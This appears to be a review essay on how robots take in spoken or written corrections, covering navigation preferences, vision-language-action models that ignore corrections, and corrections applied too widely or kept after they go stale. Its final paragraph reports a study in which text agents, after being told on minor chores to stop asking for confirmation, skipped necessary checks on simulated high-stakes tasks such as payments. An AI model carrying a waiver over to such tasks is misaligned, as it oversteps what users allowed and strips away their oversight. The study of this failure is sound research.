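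Vague wording blocked off too much floor. In a simulated living room with a workout corner, the command to avoid the "floormat and weights" blocked an area 0.83 times the correct size. With "exercise station", the blocked area was 4.04 times the correct size and covered most of the room. Blocking too much floor is safer than blocking too little, but it could close the only way through.

The published update adds areas to avoid but never removes them. This works for the rug but not for the caution tape, which someone will eventually take down. The detector also receives all of the user's earlier commands with each new image, so it could mark a rug in the next room even if the user doesn't mind the robot driving over that one.

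Software can also misunderstand a sentence and add the error to the robot's map. *Natural-Language to Nav2* (2026) converts operators' instructions into structured policies for Nav2, an open-source navigation package. Its benchmark counts both successful conversions and cases where the software accepted a policy with the wrong meaning. The paper calls for further tests that follow an instruction from the operator's words to the robot's actions.

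### A manner of moving

A request such as "take more distance to humans" should apply in every room. *Hey Robot! Personalizing Robot Navigation through Model Predictive Control* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2024) builds such requests into the weighted total that the robot's planner uses to compare movements. The planner picks the movement with the lowest total, using model predictive control, the method that LMPC applied to conversations. For a robot following a path, the total has five terms: two for straying from the path and one each for speed, acceleration and turning.

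The user types a request, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, decides whether the existing terms cover it. If they do, the model rates the importance of each term from 0 to 10, and a program calculates each weight as

w = z / z̄,

where z is the term's rating and z̄ is the average of all the ratings. If the terms don't cover the request, the model writes code for a new cost function. Avoiding collisions is a separate constraint, which a new cost function leaves in place.

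Because each rating is divided by the average, its weight can fall even when the rating rises. Suppose all five ratings start at 5, so every weight is 1. The user types "be smoother", and the model raises acceleration and turning to 7 but both path terms to 10. The average is now 7.8, so acceleration and turning each have a weight of about 0.9, and the robot may move less smoothly than before. This kind of error occurred in two of ten attempts with "be smoother". The requests to be faster and to keep more distance worked every time.

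In a simulated corridor, the robot's closest approach to a pedestrian averaged 0.22 m over ten runs. When the user asked it to keep at least 1.5 m away, this rose to 1.16 m, still short of the request. "Drive carefully" slowed the robot from 2.49 to 1.38 m/s, but its closest approach shrank to 0.15 m. The model apparently treated "carefully" as "slowly", though a pedestrian might well have meant "further away".

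A change of weights takes about three seconds to reach the planner, and a new cost function takes about seven. At the corridor speed, the robot covers over 7 m in three seconds and may already have passed the person who complained.

The model receives the current settings with each new request, so "keep more distance" can still apply after a later "be faster". A new task, such as "follow the closest human", is more likely to erase the correction, even though it should still apply. The model writes a new cost function for the task, and the paper's example of one has no term for a safe distance. In the laboratory, a user kept giving a real robot new instructions as it drove among four people, but Martinez-Baselga and colleagues don't report whether earlier requests stayed in force.

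### Rules with a context

In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) store a user's request as a written rule, along with the situation where it applies. Users can read and edit these rules, as they can with DROC's notes.

Suppose a shopper tells the robot, "Please keep clear of my path around me!" A VLM describes the camera image, including the type of room, the lighting, the objects and whether anyone is present. A language model compares the remark with the stored rules and adds, changes or deletes one. The new rule might be to stay as far as possible from people in a supermarket. Another query takes the rules that fit the current scene and produces four numbers between 0 and 1,

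λ = (λ_effic, λ_Odist, λ_Hdist, λ_velocity),

which set the importance of a short path, distance from objects, distance from people and speed. Here λ_Hdist would be at least 0.8.

These numbers are inputs to a policy that Sethuraman and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward during training was a weighted sum of several objectives, and the policy received the weights as an input, so it can change its driving style when the weights change, without further training.

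The researchers tested a Toyota robot in an office, a home kitchen and a supermarket, with five runs per condition between fixed start and goal positions. The table compares the robot's normal behaviour with its behaviour after a request to stay as far from people as possible.

| Location | Average distance to people | Average speed | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 1.01 → 1.25 m | 0.23 → 0.17 m/s | 2.82 → 2.66 m |
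| Home | 1.42 → 2.01 m | 0.24 → 0.09 m/s | 3.26 → 3.88 m |
| Supermarket | 0.94 → 1.23 m | 0.20 → 0.12 m/s | 2.31 → 3.28 m |

The robot kept 24% to 42% further away in all three places. It also slowed down without being asked to. At these average speeds, the trip at home would take about 43 seconds instead of 14. When the user asked for the shortest path at home, the robot took a shorter one (2.96 m), but at 0.09 m/s the trip would still take more than twice as long as normal.

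During those shortest-path runs, the robot also stayed 1.94 m from people, almost as far as when the user had asked for distance. The earlier rule may still have been in memory, as the paper doesn't specify whether the researchers cleared it between conditions. The office results are evidence against that explanation, because a request for a different speed brought the distance back to 1.07 m, close to normal.

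The system is too slow to act on a remark made during a run. Describing the scene takes 9.6 seconds on average, updating the rules 5.9 and choosing the numbers 3.3, for a total of about 19 seconds. A normal run lasted 12 to 14 seconds, so even a remark made at the start would have taken effect after the robot had arrived. The experiments therefore show that a stated preference changes how the robot drives, but not that a person can correct the robot while it is driving.

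In a separate study, 24 people looked at pictures of rooms and described how a robot should move in them. Two language models turned the descriptions into rules, and the participants rated the clarity of the better model's rules at 6.35 out of 7. The participants had not seen the robot attempt anything, so their descriptions were closer to instructions than to corrections. The researchers didn't run the resulting numbers on the robot during the study.

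The stored context could also make a rule too narrow. If the user doesn't mention a situation, the program can fill one in from the camera image. Someone who says "keep further from people" in the kitchen may get a rule that applies only in kitchens, and have to repeat the correction in the hall. The robot may also often fail to notice that a rule about an object, such as a glass bottle, applies. In tests on photographs, the chosen VLM identified the type of room 98.6% of the time but only 53.6% of the objects.

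### A passing obstacle

A correction about a temporary obstacle, such as a cart in a doorway, should expire. *AVALON* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a four-legged robot a floor plan as a network of numbered places and connections. For each place and connection, the program stores a physical state (unknown, clear or blocked), a description and a permission (allowed or forbidden). Only a person can change the permission, and only the robot's own observations can change the physical state.

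If a user reports a cart at the office entrance, the program therefore records the report as unconfirmed instead of marking the entrance as blocked. When a route next takes the robot there, the robot looks for the cart and measures whether there is room to pass, and the program records the result. This way, an outdated report doesn't make the robot avoid the entrance permanently. The robot can't check whether a room is off-limits in the same way, because an open door doesn't mean that it may enter. The design therefore keeps permissions separate, although Xia and colleagues leave parsing and enforcing structured rules to future work.

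They tested the cart report in five trials on a 20-metre route to a meeting room. Each time, the robot found the doorway clear, recorded this and reached the room, taking 78.7 seconds on average. The doorway was never blocked, so a program that recorded "clear" without looking would have got the same result. The trials also don't show what happens when the robot confirms that a cart is there and someone later moves it. The user had to identify the doorway by its number on the plan, so the robot didn't have to work out what "that door" meant.

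### Reuse on later routes

None of these experiments tested whether a correction given on one route affected what the robot did on another. A search of navigation research from 2023 to 2026 found no such test. Santos and colleagues kept the start and goal fixed, and in Xia and colleagues' trials the user reported the cart again each time.

The closest result is an offline test by Sethuraman and colleagues. They built up a set of rules by adding people's preferences one at a time, then had language models choose the four numbers for 27 pictured scenes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best model's choices differed from the researchers' own by 0.10 on average. This suggests that a model can apply rules from a growing collection, but the researchers did not test the choices on a moving robot.

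Other systems retain corrections for later use. *Incremental Learning of Humanoid Robot Behavior from Natural Interaction* (2023) stores corrected exchanges in a humanoid robot's memory and retrieves them for similar requests, but it covers the robot's general behaviour rather than its routes. *PREDILECT* (2024) uses written feedback from online workers to train a navigation policy. What the policy learns from this feedback is stored in its weights, so it carries over to every route.

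A direct test would need little equipment. Someone could tell the robot once to stay off a rug, then send it the next day from a different room to a different goal, with the rug on the shortest path. A second trip, after someone had rolled up the rug, would show whether the robot still avoided that part of the floor.

Navigation researchers already test programs across successive trips, using simpler feedback. In *Remember, Replay, Adapt* (2026), a program that follows written directions stores its past successes and failures and keeps learning from them on later trips. This improved navigation on three benchmarks, but the feedback records only whether a trip succeeded, not which door was the wrong one.

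## When robot models fail to follow a correction

Most of the systems described so far depend on the policy acting on the corrections it receives. That was reasonable to expect of RT-H and YAY Robot, which had trained on many short phrases about movement. Most VLAs, however, learn from recordings labelled only with the task, such as "put the carrot on the plate". Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested whether such models can use a sentence about how to do the task, such as "lower the gripper further down before closing it", and found little sign that they can.

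### Trying again, with and without a correction

The tests ran in the SIMPLER simulator, using a small robot arm and four tasks: putting a spoon on a towel, a carrot on a plate and an eggplant in a basket, and stacking one block on another. Five publicly available VLAs each attempted every task three times from each of 24 starting layouts. They failed 684 of the 1,440 attempts.

For each failure, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro received a video of the attempt and a timeline of measurements from the simulator, such as the distance between the gripper and the object. It used these to diagnose the failure and write a correction of one or two sentences. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 corrections against the videos. They judged that 44 identified the real cause of the failure and that the robot could have carried out all 50.

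They then reran each failed attempt from the same starting layout. These policies build their actions from random noise, which is set by a number called the seed. A plain retry used a new seed and the original instruction. To test the correction, they kept the old seed and added the correction to the instruction. They also tested a reversed correction, changing "further to the right" to "further to the left", for example.

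The retry rescued 20.9% of the failures, the correction 10.2% and the reversed correction 8.2%. All five models did better with the retry than with the correction, though the difference was statistically clear for only three. For π0, the VLA used in Hi Robot, the retry rescued 48 of 133 failures and the correction rescued 23.

Those 23 successes alone don't show that the corrections worked. A policy with a random element sometimes fails through bad luck, and a second attempt may go better by chance. π0 succeeded in about 54% of its first attempts, so it could do these tasks some of the time. The retry shows how many failures would have disappeared anyway, and corrections need to beat that figure to count as helping.

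When researchers rerun only the failures, a retry can succeed by luck and make a useless correction look effective. YAY Robot compared corrected attempts with uncorrected ones without selecting the failures first, so luck affected both groups. But a program that saves a correction whenever the next attempt succeeds could fill its memory with corrections that made no difference.

The reversed corrections test whether the meaning of a correction matters. Four of the five models did slightly better with the true correction than with its opposite, which may be a faint effect of meaning, but the difference was not clear for any single model.

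Park and colleagues also tried adding a neutral sentence, asking the robot to follow the instruction and succeed. This rescued 19.7% of the failures, almost as many as the retry did, even though the seed stayed the same. Apparently, a small change in wording alters the robot's movements enough to give it another chance to succeed. The extra length therefore doesn't explain why corrections did worse, and Park and colleagues conclude that the content of the corrections acts as noise.

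The timing of the corrections does not seem to explain the gap between corrections and retries. The robot received each correction before it started, although about 90% of them referred to a particular moment, as "before closing it" does. But in 40% to 47% of the failures, the critical part of the attempt began at the first step, so the correction came at the right time, and the gap was no smaller in those cases.

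In a further experiment that resembled Hi Robot more closely, a VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, watched the robot and could add a sentence every eight steps. When it did so only after detecting a failure, average success fell by about one percentage point. When it gave a new instruction at every check, success fell by 12.9 points for the three general-purpose VLAs and 17.0 for the two designed to follow instructions more closely. Nobody checked the VLM's sentences, so bad advice may have caused some of the drop.

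### Why the words add so little

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trace the problem to how people collect robot data. An operator usually repeats one task many times in the same scene. If every image of a closed cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", a policy can learn to open cabinets from the image alone. In the notation of information theory,

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v),

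where v is the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image, and I(ℓ; a | v) is how much the instruction then reveals about the action. If a scene appears with four equally likely tasks, the right-hand side is 2 bits. If it always appears with the same task, the right-hand side is zero, and the words add nothing that the policy could learn from.

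*APT* (2026) explains why training then tends to produce a policy that ignores words. If the remaining uncertainty is at most ε, the best policy without words has a training loss at most ε higher than the best policy with them. The policy without words is also simpler, so training is more likely to find it.

Lian and colleagues tested this by training VLAs without any instructions. On 24 tasks in a simulated kitchen, a model trained this way succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for one trained with instructions. It also scored between 86.0% and 99.6% on three of the four task sets in LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark. On the fourth, called Goal, where the same arrangement of objects appears with several tasks, it succeeded only 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% with instructions.

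Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, found a similar pattern when they translated LIBERO's instructions into nine languages. With Chinese instructions, the VLA OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded on 76.0% of attempts in the Object set, where the task can usually be inferred from the scene. On the Goal set its success rate was 9.8%, coincidentally the same as that of Lian and colleagues' wordless model.

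The problem is probably worse for corrections. In most robot datasets, a single sentence covers the whole recording, so the words stay the same while the arm approaches, grasps and lifts. A policy can learn from these recordings to identify the task from the words, but they contain almost no examples of words being used to adjust a movement. Park and colleagues propose that this caused their results. They also found that the models gave corrections between 0.41 and 1.03 times as much attention as the task instruction. Even the models near the top of that range did not clearly benefit from the corrections.

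### Training on richer wording

To test their explanation, Park and colleagues kept the recorded movements and changed only the text. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini to write 272,662 sentences describing how the robot moves in each segment of a recording, such as "Move down over the spoon in the basket". The researchers then trained two versions of each of the five kinds of VLA, one with these sentences added to the task instruction and one with the original instructions for comparison.

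They measured direction separately from success. If a correction specifies "right", the gripper should end up further right than it does with the reversed correction. A policy that ignores the words would pass this test about half the time. The table gives all results in percent.

| Models | Failures rerun | Retry | Correction | Reversed correction | Neutral sentence | Moved in the right direction |
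|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public versions | 684 | 20.9 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 19.7 | 53.5 |
| Trained on original wording | 1,046 | 13.1 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 52.7 |
| Trained on richer wording | 963 | 14.4 | 12.1 | 9.6 | 11.8 | 84.4 |

The richer wording made the arm respond to directions, increasing its typical movement in the requested direction from 0.15 cm to 1.74 cm. Constant instructions from the VLM also did less harm, lowering success by 2.0 points instead of 13.1.

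Even so, corrections rescued no more failures than retries did, and hardly more than the neutral sentence. Only one of the five retrained models did better with corrections than with retries (21.0% against 16.5%), and that difference could be due to chance. Moving the right way may not be enough if the arm moves too far or at the wrong time. Park and colleagues suggest instead that success in these tasks depends largely on the scene and on luck. But the scene can't be the whole explanation, because Lian and colleagues' wordless model almost never succeeded in the same simulator.

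Park and colleagues therefore designed three tasks in which the robot needs the extra sentence. It has to reach a carrot around an invisible barrier, grasp the carrot by a particular end, or put a spoon on a particular half of a towel. In the barrier task, every model went over the barrier in all its successful attempts, breaking the rule. In the other two tasks, the models trained on richer wording followed the sentence in 35.3% and 44.4% of their successful attempts, no better than chance.

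The new training sentences help explain this. About 83.5% of them contained a direction of movement, but only 0.004% identified part of an object by its colour. The models seem to have learned the kind of guidance they saw in training without generalizing to other kinds. The results are therefore limited evidence about RT-H or YAY Robot, whose policies had trained on the sort of phrase users later gave them. The experiments also covered only one simulated arm and short tasks, and a model wrote the corrections.

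### Changes inside the model

Other researchers have tried to give language more influence over the robot's actions by changing the model or its training. LangForce, one of the five VLAs in Park and colleagues' tests, compares what it can predict from the image alone with what it can predict from the image and the instruction together. Training then favours internal features from which the instruction can be recovered. This raised success in SIMPLER from 55.2% to 66.5%. But when Park and colleagues reran LangForce's failures, 6.0% succeeded with a correction and 9.5% succeeded when retried without one. Making a model better at identifying the task apparently doesn't make it better at following corrections about how to do it.

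In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) gave the robot misleading visual clues. In their training recordings for a real arm, a purple cup always went to the left, with a blue towel in the background, and a green cup always went to the right, without the towel. When they swapped the clues, a small VLA called SmolVLA-V1 always followed the clues and never the instruction. By blocking attention inside simulated versions of such models, they found that the images pull the action towards the clue in the early layers, and that in some models the words partly correct this later.

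Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that predicts the task from the image features, and trains the image-processing part of the network to make that classifier fail. This keeps the image features shifting, which makes the words a more reliable guide to the task. With task scrubbing, SmolVLA-V1 succeeded in all its attempts with swapped clues. In simulation, π0's success rate rose from 0% to 48%, but for its successor, π0.5, the method worked in only two of three training runs. All the experiments used pairs of tasks, so they show that a robot can learn to follow "left" or "right" as part of an instruction, which is easier than following a free-form correction.

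In *Lost in Reconstruction*, Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) changed how the model represents actions. Many VLAs choose from a list of codes, each standing for part of a short movement. Researchers usually design the codes to reproduce recorded movements accurately, but movements that people would describe with different verbs can then get the same code. Li and colleagues also required that a language model be able to recover the instruction from the codes. One of the resulting codes was used almost only for flipping. Success on the four SIMPLER tasks rose from 42.7% to 71.9%, but they didn't test corrections.

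Dong and colleagues adjusted the model's internal state as it ran, without changing its weights. They moved the state towards states stored from attempts with English instructions, but only at steps where the action depended heavily on the words. Across the nine other languages, π0.5's average success rose from 57.5% to 81.1%. Adjusting every step gave 80.5%, so choosing the steps contributed little. The method needs stored examples of suitable behaviour, which a robot won't have for an unfamiliar correction.

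In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered LIBERO instructions and traced the effects through π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia. Reversing a direction had some of the largest effects, while naming an object that wasn't in the scene had little effect. This doesn't necessarily contradict Park and colleagues, because directions in these instructions help to identify the target, as in "the left plate", rather than adjust a movement. The study also compares each prediction with the original recording, so it shows that the words influence the action, but not that the robot uses them correctly. The result is more reliable for GR00T because fast estimates of the effects correlated closely with direct measurements for that model (0.95), but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09).

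### Where a misunderstanding arises

If a user says "move the cup a bit to the left" and the arm does something else, the cause may be a speech recognition error rather than the policy. In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025), three people spoke 30 commands to a robot arm, and the software recognized 97.9% of them on average, with errors only in the longer ones. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026) reports that a robot's software got about 7% of characters wrong for one speaker, even with background noise. Neither result shows how often such errors cause a task to fail.

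The nearest measurement comes from *RealWebAssist* (2025), which tested a web assistant. Background noise raised the share of wrongly transcribed words from 1.4% to 28.1%. Automatic transcription lowered task success by 1.9%, and noise lowered it by another 1.9%, to 6.5%. If these drops are percentage points, the assistant lost more than a third of its successes. A short spoken correction may be easier to transcribe than a long request, but it also offers less context for repairing an error, such as "lift" in place of "left".

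Some researchers avoid transcription by feeding speech directly to the policy. *VLAS* (2025) argues that a separate speech recognizer passes its mistakes on to the robot. In *Late Breaking Results*, Nan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a version of π0.5 that takes speech directly and starts moving after 109 milliseconds instead of 324. It succeeded 89.2% and 86.0% of the time on two LIBERO task sets, compared with 95.6% and 95.0% for a system with a speech recognizer. The paper's label for the recognizer system suggests that its policy received the correct text, in which case the comparison leaves out transcription errors. The voices were also synthetic.

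A robot may go to the wrong object even when given the right words. In *ManipScope* (2026), seven systems touched the correct target first in 16 to 28 of 35 attempts. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tested six VLAs by requesting a different object in a familiar scene. Two of them always closed the gripper where the scene's original task required it. π0 and two related models usually went to the place where the requested object had stood in training. When the researchers swapped that object with another, π0.5 closed its gripper on the requested object in only 42 of 200 attempts, and the other models never did. These models had apparently linked the object's name to a location.

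Park and colleagues measured errors of direction more directly than other errors. The public models moved in the correct direction for 60.6% of sideways corrections and 52.6% of vertical ones. In the sideways figure, "right" means right from the camera's viewpoint, which may not be the viewpoint a user has in mind. The study didn't measure whether the models moved a suitable distance when told "a bit", and the richer training sentences contained no numerical distances from which a model could learn this.

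Finally, the robot may receive a clear command and carry it out badly, or its low-level policy may never have learned the movement, as could happen with YAY Robot. In *Instruct2Act* (2026), a real arm failed 8 of 80 instructed trials. Three failures arose in the part of the system that produces movements, from causes such as inaccurate object detection and slipping grasps, and three more came from software delays and freezes. If a grasp slips and the user repeats the correction, the next grasp may well hold, but it might have held even if the user had said nothing.

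## When a correction is applied too widely

The models in Park and colleagues' tests mostly failed to act on corrections. A robot that does act on a correction and remembers it can instead apply it too widely.

### Four readings of one remark

Suppose a robot is tidying a kitchen and puts a carving knife on a low shelf. The user says, "Don't put that there." They may mean this knife, because it has its own case. They may mean all knives, because a child can reach the shelf. They may mean the shelf itself, because it is coming off the wall. Or they may mean only today, because the shelf is still wet from being wiped.

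The next day, the robot has to put away the carving knife, a bread knife and a bowl, and the low shelf is the nearest free space. The table shows what the robot does under each interpretation of the correction.

| Reading of "Don't put that there" | Carving knife | Bread knife | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| This object | Elsewhere | Low shelf | Low shelf |
| This kind of object | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Low shelf |
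| This place | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Elsewhere |
| This occasion | Low shelf | Low shelf | Low shelf |

If the user meant all knives but the robot applies the correction too narrowly, it leaves the bread knife within the child's reach and the user will probably object again. If it applies the correction too widely, it puts the bowl on a higher shelf and probably nobody comments. The robot then gets no evidence of its mistake, because it no longer puts the bowl lower down, where it could learn that the user doesn't mind.

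In *CRAFT*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated test around this problem. The robot learns whether an action was acceptable only if it carries out the action. In their example, a robot sets a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table, and a person says "Not there." The person may want drinks kept away from the laptop or from the edge.

Suppose the robot considers only these two rules and starts with each at 50%. The remark fits both, so neither probability changes. Later, when the laptop is in the middle of the table, the robot puts a glass on the original spot and the person accepts it. The rule-learning part of CRAFT allows a 5% chance that a verdict is misleading, so the laptop rule rises to 95% and the edge rule falls to 5%. If the robot had avoided the spot to be safe, both would still be at 50%.

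### OopsieRecover: a correction with a condition attached

Users could narrow down the possible rules by giving a reason and showing the robot what to do instead. *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. A person watches a VLA control the robot, takes over physically when it is about to fail, and then hands back control. The person also describes the correction in words, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate", and labels its type. A program can use these labels to group corrections made for the same reason, so the user helps decide how widely each correction applies.

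Suppose the robot is about to knock a mug against a coffee machine. A VLM receives the task, the person's description and the camera images, and picks out the things that matter, such as the mug, the edge of the machine and the tray. Other software represents each of these as a set of points in space and tracks them through the recording. The VLM then proposes an explanation for the takeover and writes it as a small program that computes a cost,

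C = G(K + λT).

G is the gate, which is 1 when the correction applies and 0 when it doesn't. K measures how badly the robot is violating the correction, T measures how far it is from making progress on the task, and λ sets the weight given to progress. In the mug example, G could be 1 only while the robot is placing the mug, and K could grow as the mug gets closer to the machine.

The program also needs a threshold for how large a violation should trigger the correction. It uses the lowest value of G × K that occurred, with the gate open, shortly before any of the person's takeovers. Suppose K is the number of centimetres by which the mug has entered a 5 cm safety margin. If the lowest value was 2 before one takeover and 1 before another, the threshold is 1, and the robot reacts when the mug is less than 4 cm from the machine. For a given cost, further takeovers can lower this threshold but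 never raise it, so they can only make the robot react sooner.

Before accepting the explanation, the program checks it against the recordings. The average score has to be higher before the takeover than during it or after the person hands back control. The score also has to cross the threshold at least once before each takeover. If a check fails, the VLM revises the gate, the correction term or both. After a fixed number of rounds, the program keeps the latest version, even if it still fails.

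In a new scene, the VLM finds the same kinds of things again. If the score crosses the threshold, the VLA proposes several short sequences of actions, and the program predicts how each would move the points. The robot carries out the sequence with the lowest cost. The VLA's weights never change, and a correction has no effect unless its score crosses the threshold. In OLAF, by contrast, the network must learn from images when a correction applies.

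### Success in new scenes

The simulated tasks were setting up a mug at a coffee machine, putting the lid on a blender and starting a kettle. Bahety and colleagues collected five to eight corrections per task and tested each method over 50 attempts, at three levels of difficulty. The easiest level repeated the starting position from the correction, the next rearranged the objects in the same scene, and the hardest used unfamiliar scenes.

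They compared OopsieRecover with the uncorrected VLA, π0.5, and with three other methods. A version of DAgger that fine-tuned π0.5 on the same takeovers raised success by 40% from the original starting position, but the improvement did not carry over to the harder levels. Their reimplementation of OLAF generally did worse than DAgger because the VLM often chose inaccurate actions. The third method steered π0.5 with cost functions written from the task description alone, and it did not generalize either. OopsieRecover did best at both harder levels, and the difference was statistically clear. However, it used the simulator's own physics to predict the result of each action, an advantage it would not have in a real kitchen.

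The tasks on a real arm were putting down a croffle (a croissant baked in a waffle iron), loading a coffee pod and placing an item on a shelf, with three to six corrections each. With this method, the robot completed 61.0% of the task stages, compared with 35.1% with the next-best method. But when the researchers moved the objects within the same scene, the method's lead over the uncorrected VLA was not statistically clear.

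Perhaps the most impressive result is how few corrections were needed. On the simulated mug task, the success rate after eight corrections reached 84% in 25 arrangements that the researchers had not used for corrections. The fine-tuned policy reached 28%. According to the paper's text, that policy had received the same number of corrections at that point, but according to a caption, it had received three times as many.

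The paper also claims that corrections generalize to new objects, but its three levels vary positions and scenes, and it gives no separate result for new objects. Bahety and colleagues argue that a correction needs both a description and a demonstration, because a movement doesn't show which property mattered and a sentence doesn't specify where things are. This is plausible, but they haven't measured how much the words contribute, since every description came with a demonstration and no version of OopsieRecover left out either one.

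### When the gate should stay closed

Bahety and colleagues tested whether a single correction, "avoid colliding with the steam handle", could prevent the same mistake in ten new scenes. In each scene, a person steered the robot towards the handle by remote control. Each time, the correction triggered and the robot avoided the handle.

A correction that was always active could also have scored ten out of ten on triggering, because the robot was heading for the handle in every trial. The researchers didn't report how often the correction triggered when the handle was not at risk, or whether it interfered with a different task. Success on the mug task did not fall as they increased the number of corrections from eight to 30, which is some indirect evidence that the correction did little harm, but all of those corrections were for that task.

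The checks on the recordings have a similar gap. A gate that is always open can pass both if the violation is usually greater before the takeover than after it. The checks would be stronger if they also included recordings of normal work, in which the score must stay below the threshold. This would require no extra effort from the user.

The costs depend on the relative positions of objects, so a gate could be open when a knife is near the low shelf. This covers the first three readings of "Don't put that there", but the gate has no obvious way to express "until the shelf is dry".

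A language model can also set the scope of a correction directly. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses corrections to change the features that determine a robot's behaviour. It can add a feature, generalize an existing one or mask an irrelevant one. In the kitchen, generalizing might turn a feature for carving knives into one for anything sharp. The researchers tested FLEX on navigation and arm tasks, but people corrected a moving robot only in simulation.

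### "The white shelf is full"

DROC saved a note that a white shelf was full. Unlike a preference, this can become false without the user changing their mind. Zha and colleagues had GPT-4 update its list of object states after the robot completed a skill, but that doesn't help if a person empties the shelf while the robot is in another room. The note also leads the robot to put things elsewhere, so it may never look at the shelf and find that there is space.

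A note about where something is can be easier to correct, because the robot goes to that place and can see whether the note is right. CarryOn requires the planner to update its memory whenever the robot finds that a remembered location is wrong. To test this, Wang and colleagues hid ingredients under coloured lids, let a real robot learn where they were, and then swapped them. The planner issued the right subtask 9 times out of 12, compared with 12 out of 12 when nothing had moved. In 176 simulated trials, it saved the new location and removed the old one 153 times, and sent the robot to the right place on the next request 168 times.

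For the shelf, a better note might be "The white shelf was full on Tuesday, so look before using it." AVALON similarly treats a report of a blocked doorway as a claim for the robot to check when it gets there.

Systems also make mistakes when a user's preferences change. CarryOn's planner got all 24 subtasks right when it had to remember a user's sandwich preferences, but only 20 of 24 after the user changed their diet. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) analysed 25 mistaken recommendations by text-based assistants and attributed 16 to outdated memories the assistant had failed to forget.

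Models seem to handle a change much better when someone replaces the rule outright. *LUDIUS* (2026) tested household robot models with written rules, such as serving elders before children, and then reversed the rules. Of 57 cases in which a model passed under the original rules, 56 also passed under the reversed rules. The new rule was in the model's input, so the model didn't have to detect the change or choose between two notes.

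In Zhang and colleagues' simulated robot trials, the rule sometimes changed without warning. A version of DROC that could add notes but not remove them chose and completed an acceptable action in 19 of 30 jobs after the change. A GPT-6.1 Sol agent that could edit its notes succeeded in 23, and an adaptation of CarryOn that could also revise its memory succeeded in 22 in a later comparison. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and some actions were acceptable under both the old rule and the new one. The DROC version also received only yes/no verdicts and lacked DROC's visual retrieval.

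Deleting every outdated note would create a different problem, because some situations return. For example, the shelf may fill up every December. In the simulated households of *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, a resident fell ill and then recovered. A week after the recovery, three programs that wrote notes had 426 notes that placed objects where they had been during the illness. None of these notes included the illness, and most listed a time of day or "always" as when they applied. When the researchers told one program the cause, it predicted where things would go, but in seven of eight runs a later update removed the cause from the notes.

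When the illness came back, a program that relied on written notes was disrupted almost as much as the first time. Its rate of finding displaced objects in the first room it checked fell by 51 percentage points on the first day of the first illness and by 48 on the first day of the second. The drop shrank from 59 points to 31 for a simple program that kept a list of every room where it had seen each object. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three households, but it suggests keeping old notes, with their dates and the reason they applied, instead of overwriting them.

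### Two people, one shelf

Two members of a household may give contradictory corrections, for example if one likes milk in their coffee and the other doesn't. The robot can keep a profile for each person, as CarryOn does. Wang and colleagues tested CarryOn by having a robot pack items for one of two users with different habits. The robot chose correctly for all 16 subtasks with one profile stored, and for 16 of 18 with both stored. One user's habits may have affected the other's packing, but the paper doesn't report what caused the two errors.

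Separate profiles don't help when the corrections concern something that both people share. If one parent wants the knives off the low shelf and the other keeps putting them back, the robot still has to choose one place for them. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) proposes a method for such cases. Each user can favour an option, oppose it or have no preference, and a program treats the preferences and the reasons behind them as arguments for or against each option. This depends on the robot having stored the reasons. "A child can reach it" should probably count for more than "it looks untidy", but the robot can't compare the two if it recorded only "no knives on the low shelf".

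### Testing both sides

Researchers need to establish what the user meant before they can choose cases where a correction should apply and similar cases where it should not. If the user meant all knives, the robot should keep the bread knife off the low shelf but still put the bowl there. Researchers also need to measure the robot's success rate on each item before and after the correction.

Suppose the robot puts the bread knife in a suitable place in none of 20 trials before the correction and in 18 of 20 afterwards. Suppose also that it used to put the bowl on the low shelf every time, but now does so in only 8 of 20 trials. The correction seems to have worked for the knife, but it has also spread to things the user didn't mean, which a test with knives alone would miss.

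*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to text models. One piece of feedback was to answer specific Python questions with code and no explanation. It should change the response to "Write a basic Queue class in Python", but not to "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?", which only sounds related, or to a question about the Haitian revolution. With existing methods, models that followed the feedback better also tended to change their responses to other prompts more. The researchers trained a model to follow the feedback on relevant prompts and keep its original answers on the rest. This reduced overgeneralization by 30%, and the model followed the feedback about as well as when the feedback was put in the prompt.

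For a robot, the most important cases to test are those that resemble the correction but should not be affected by it. Moving a bowl to the low shelf is a harder test than wiping the table, because it involves the same place and movement as the correction.

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested only situations where a remembered request should not apply. While text-based agents did low-stakes coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, users told them to stop asking for confirmation. The agents wrote notes about the request and later faced simulated high-stakes tasks, including payments. Without notes, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 skipped it 66% to 81% of the time and Opus 4.7 35% to 58% of the time, depending on the type of task.

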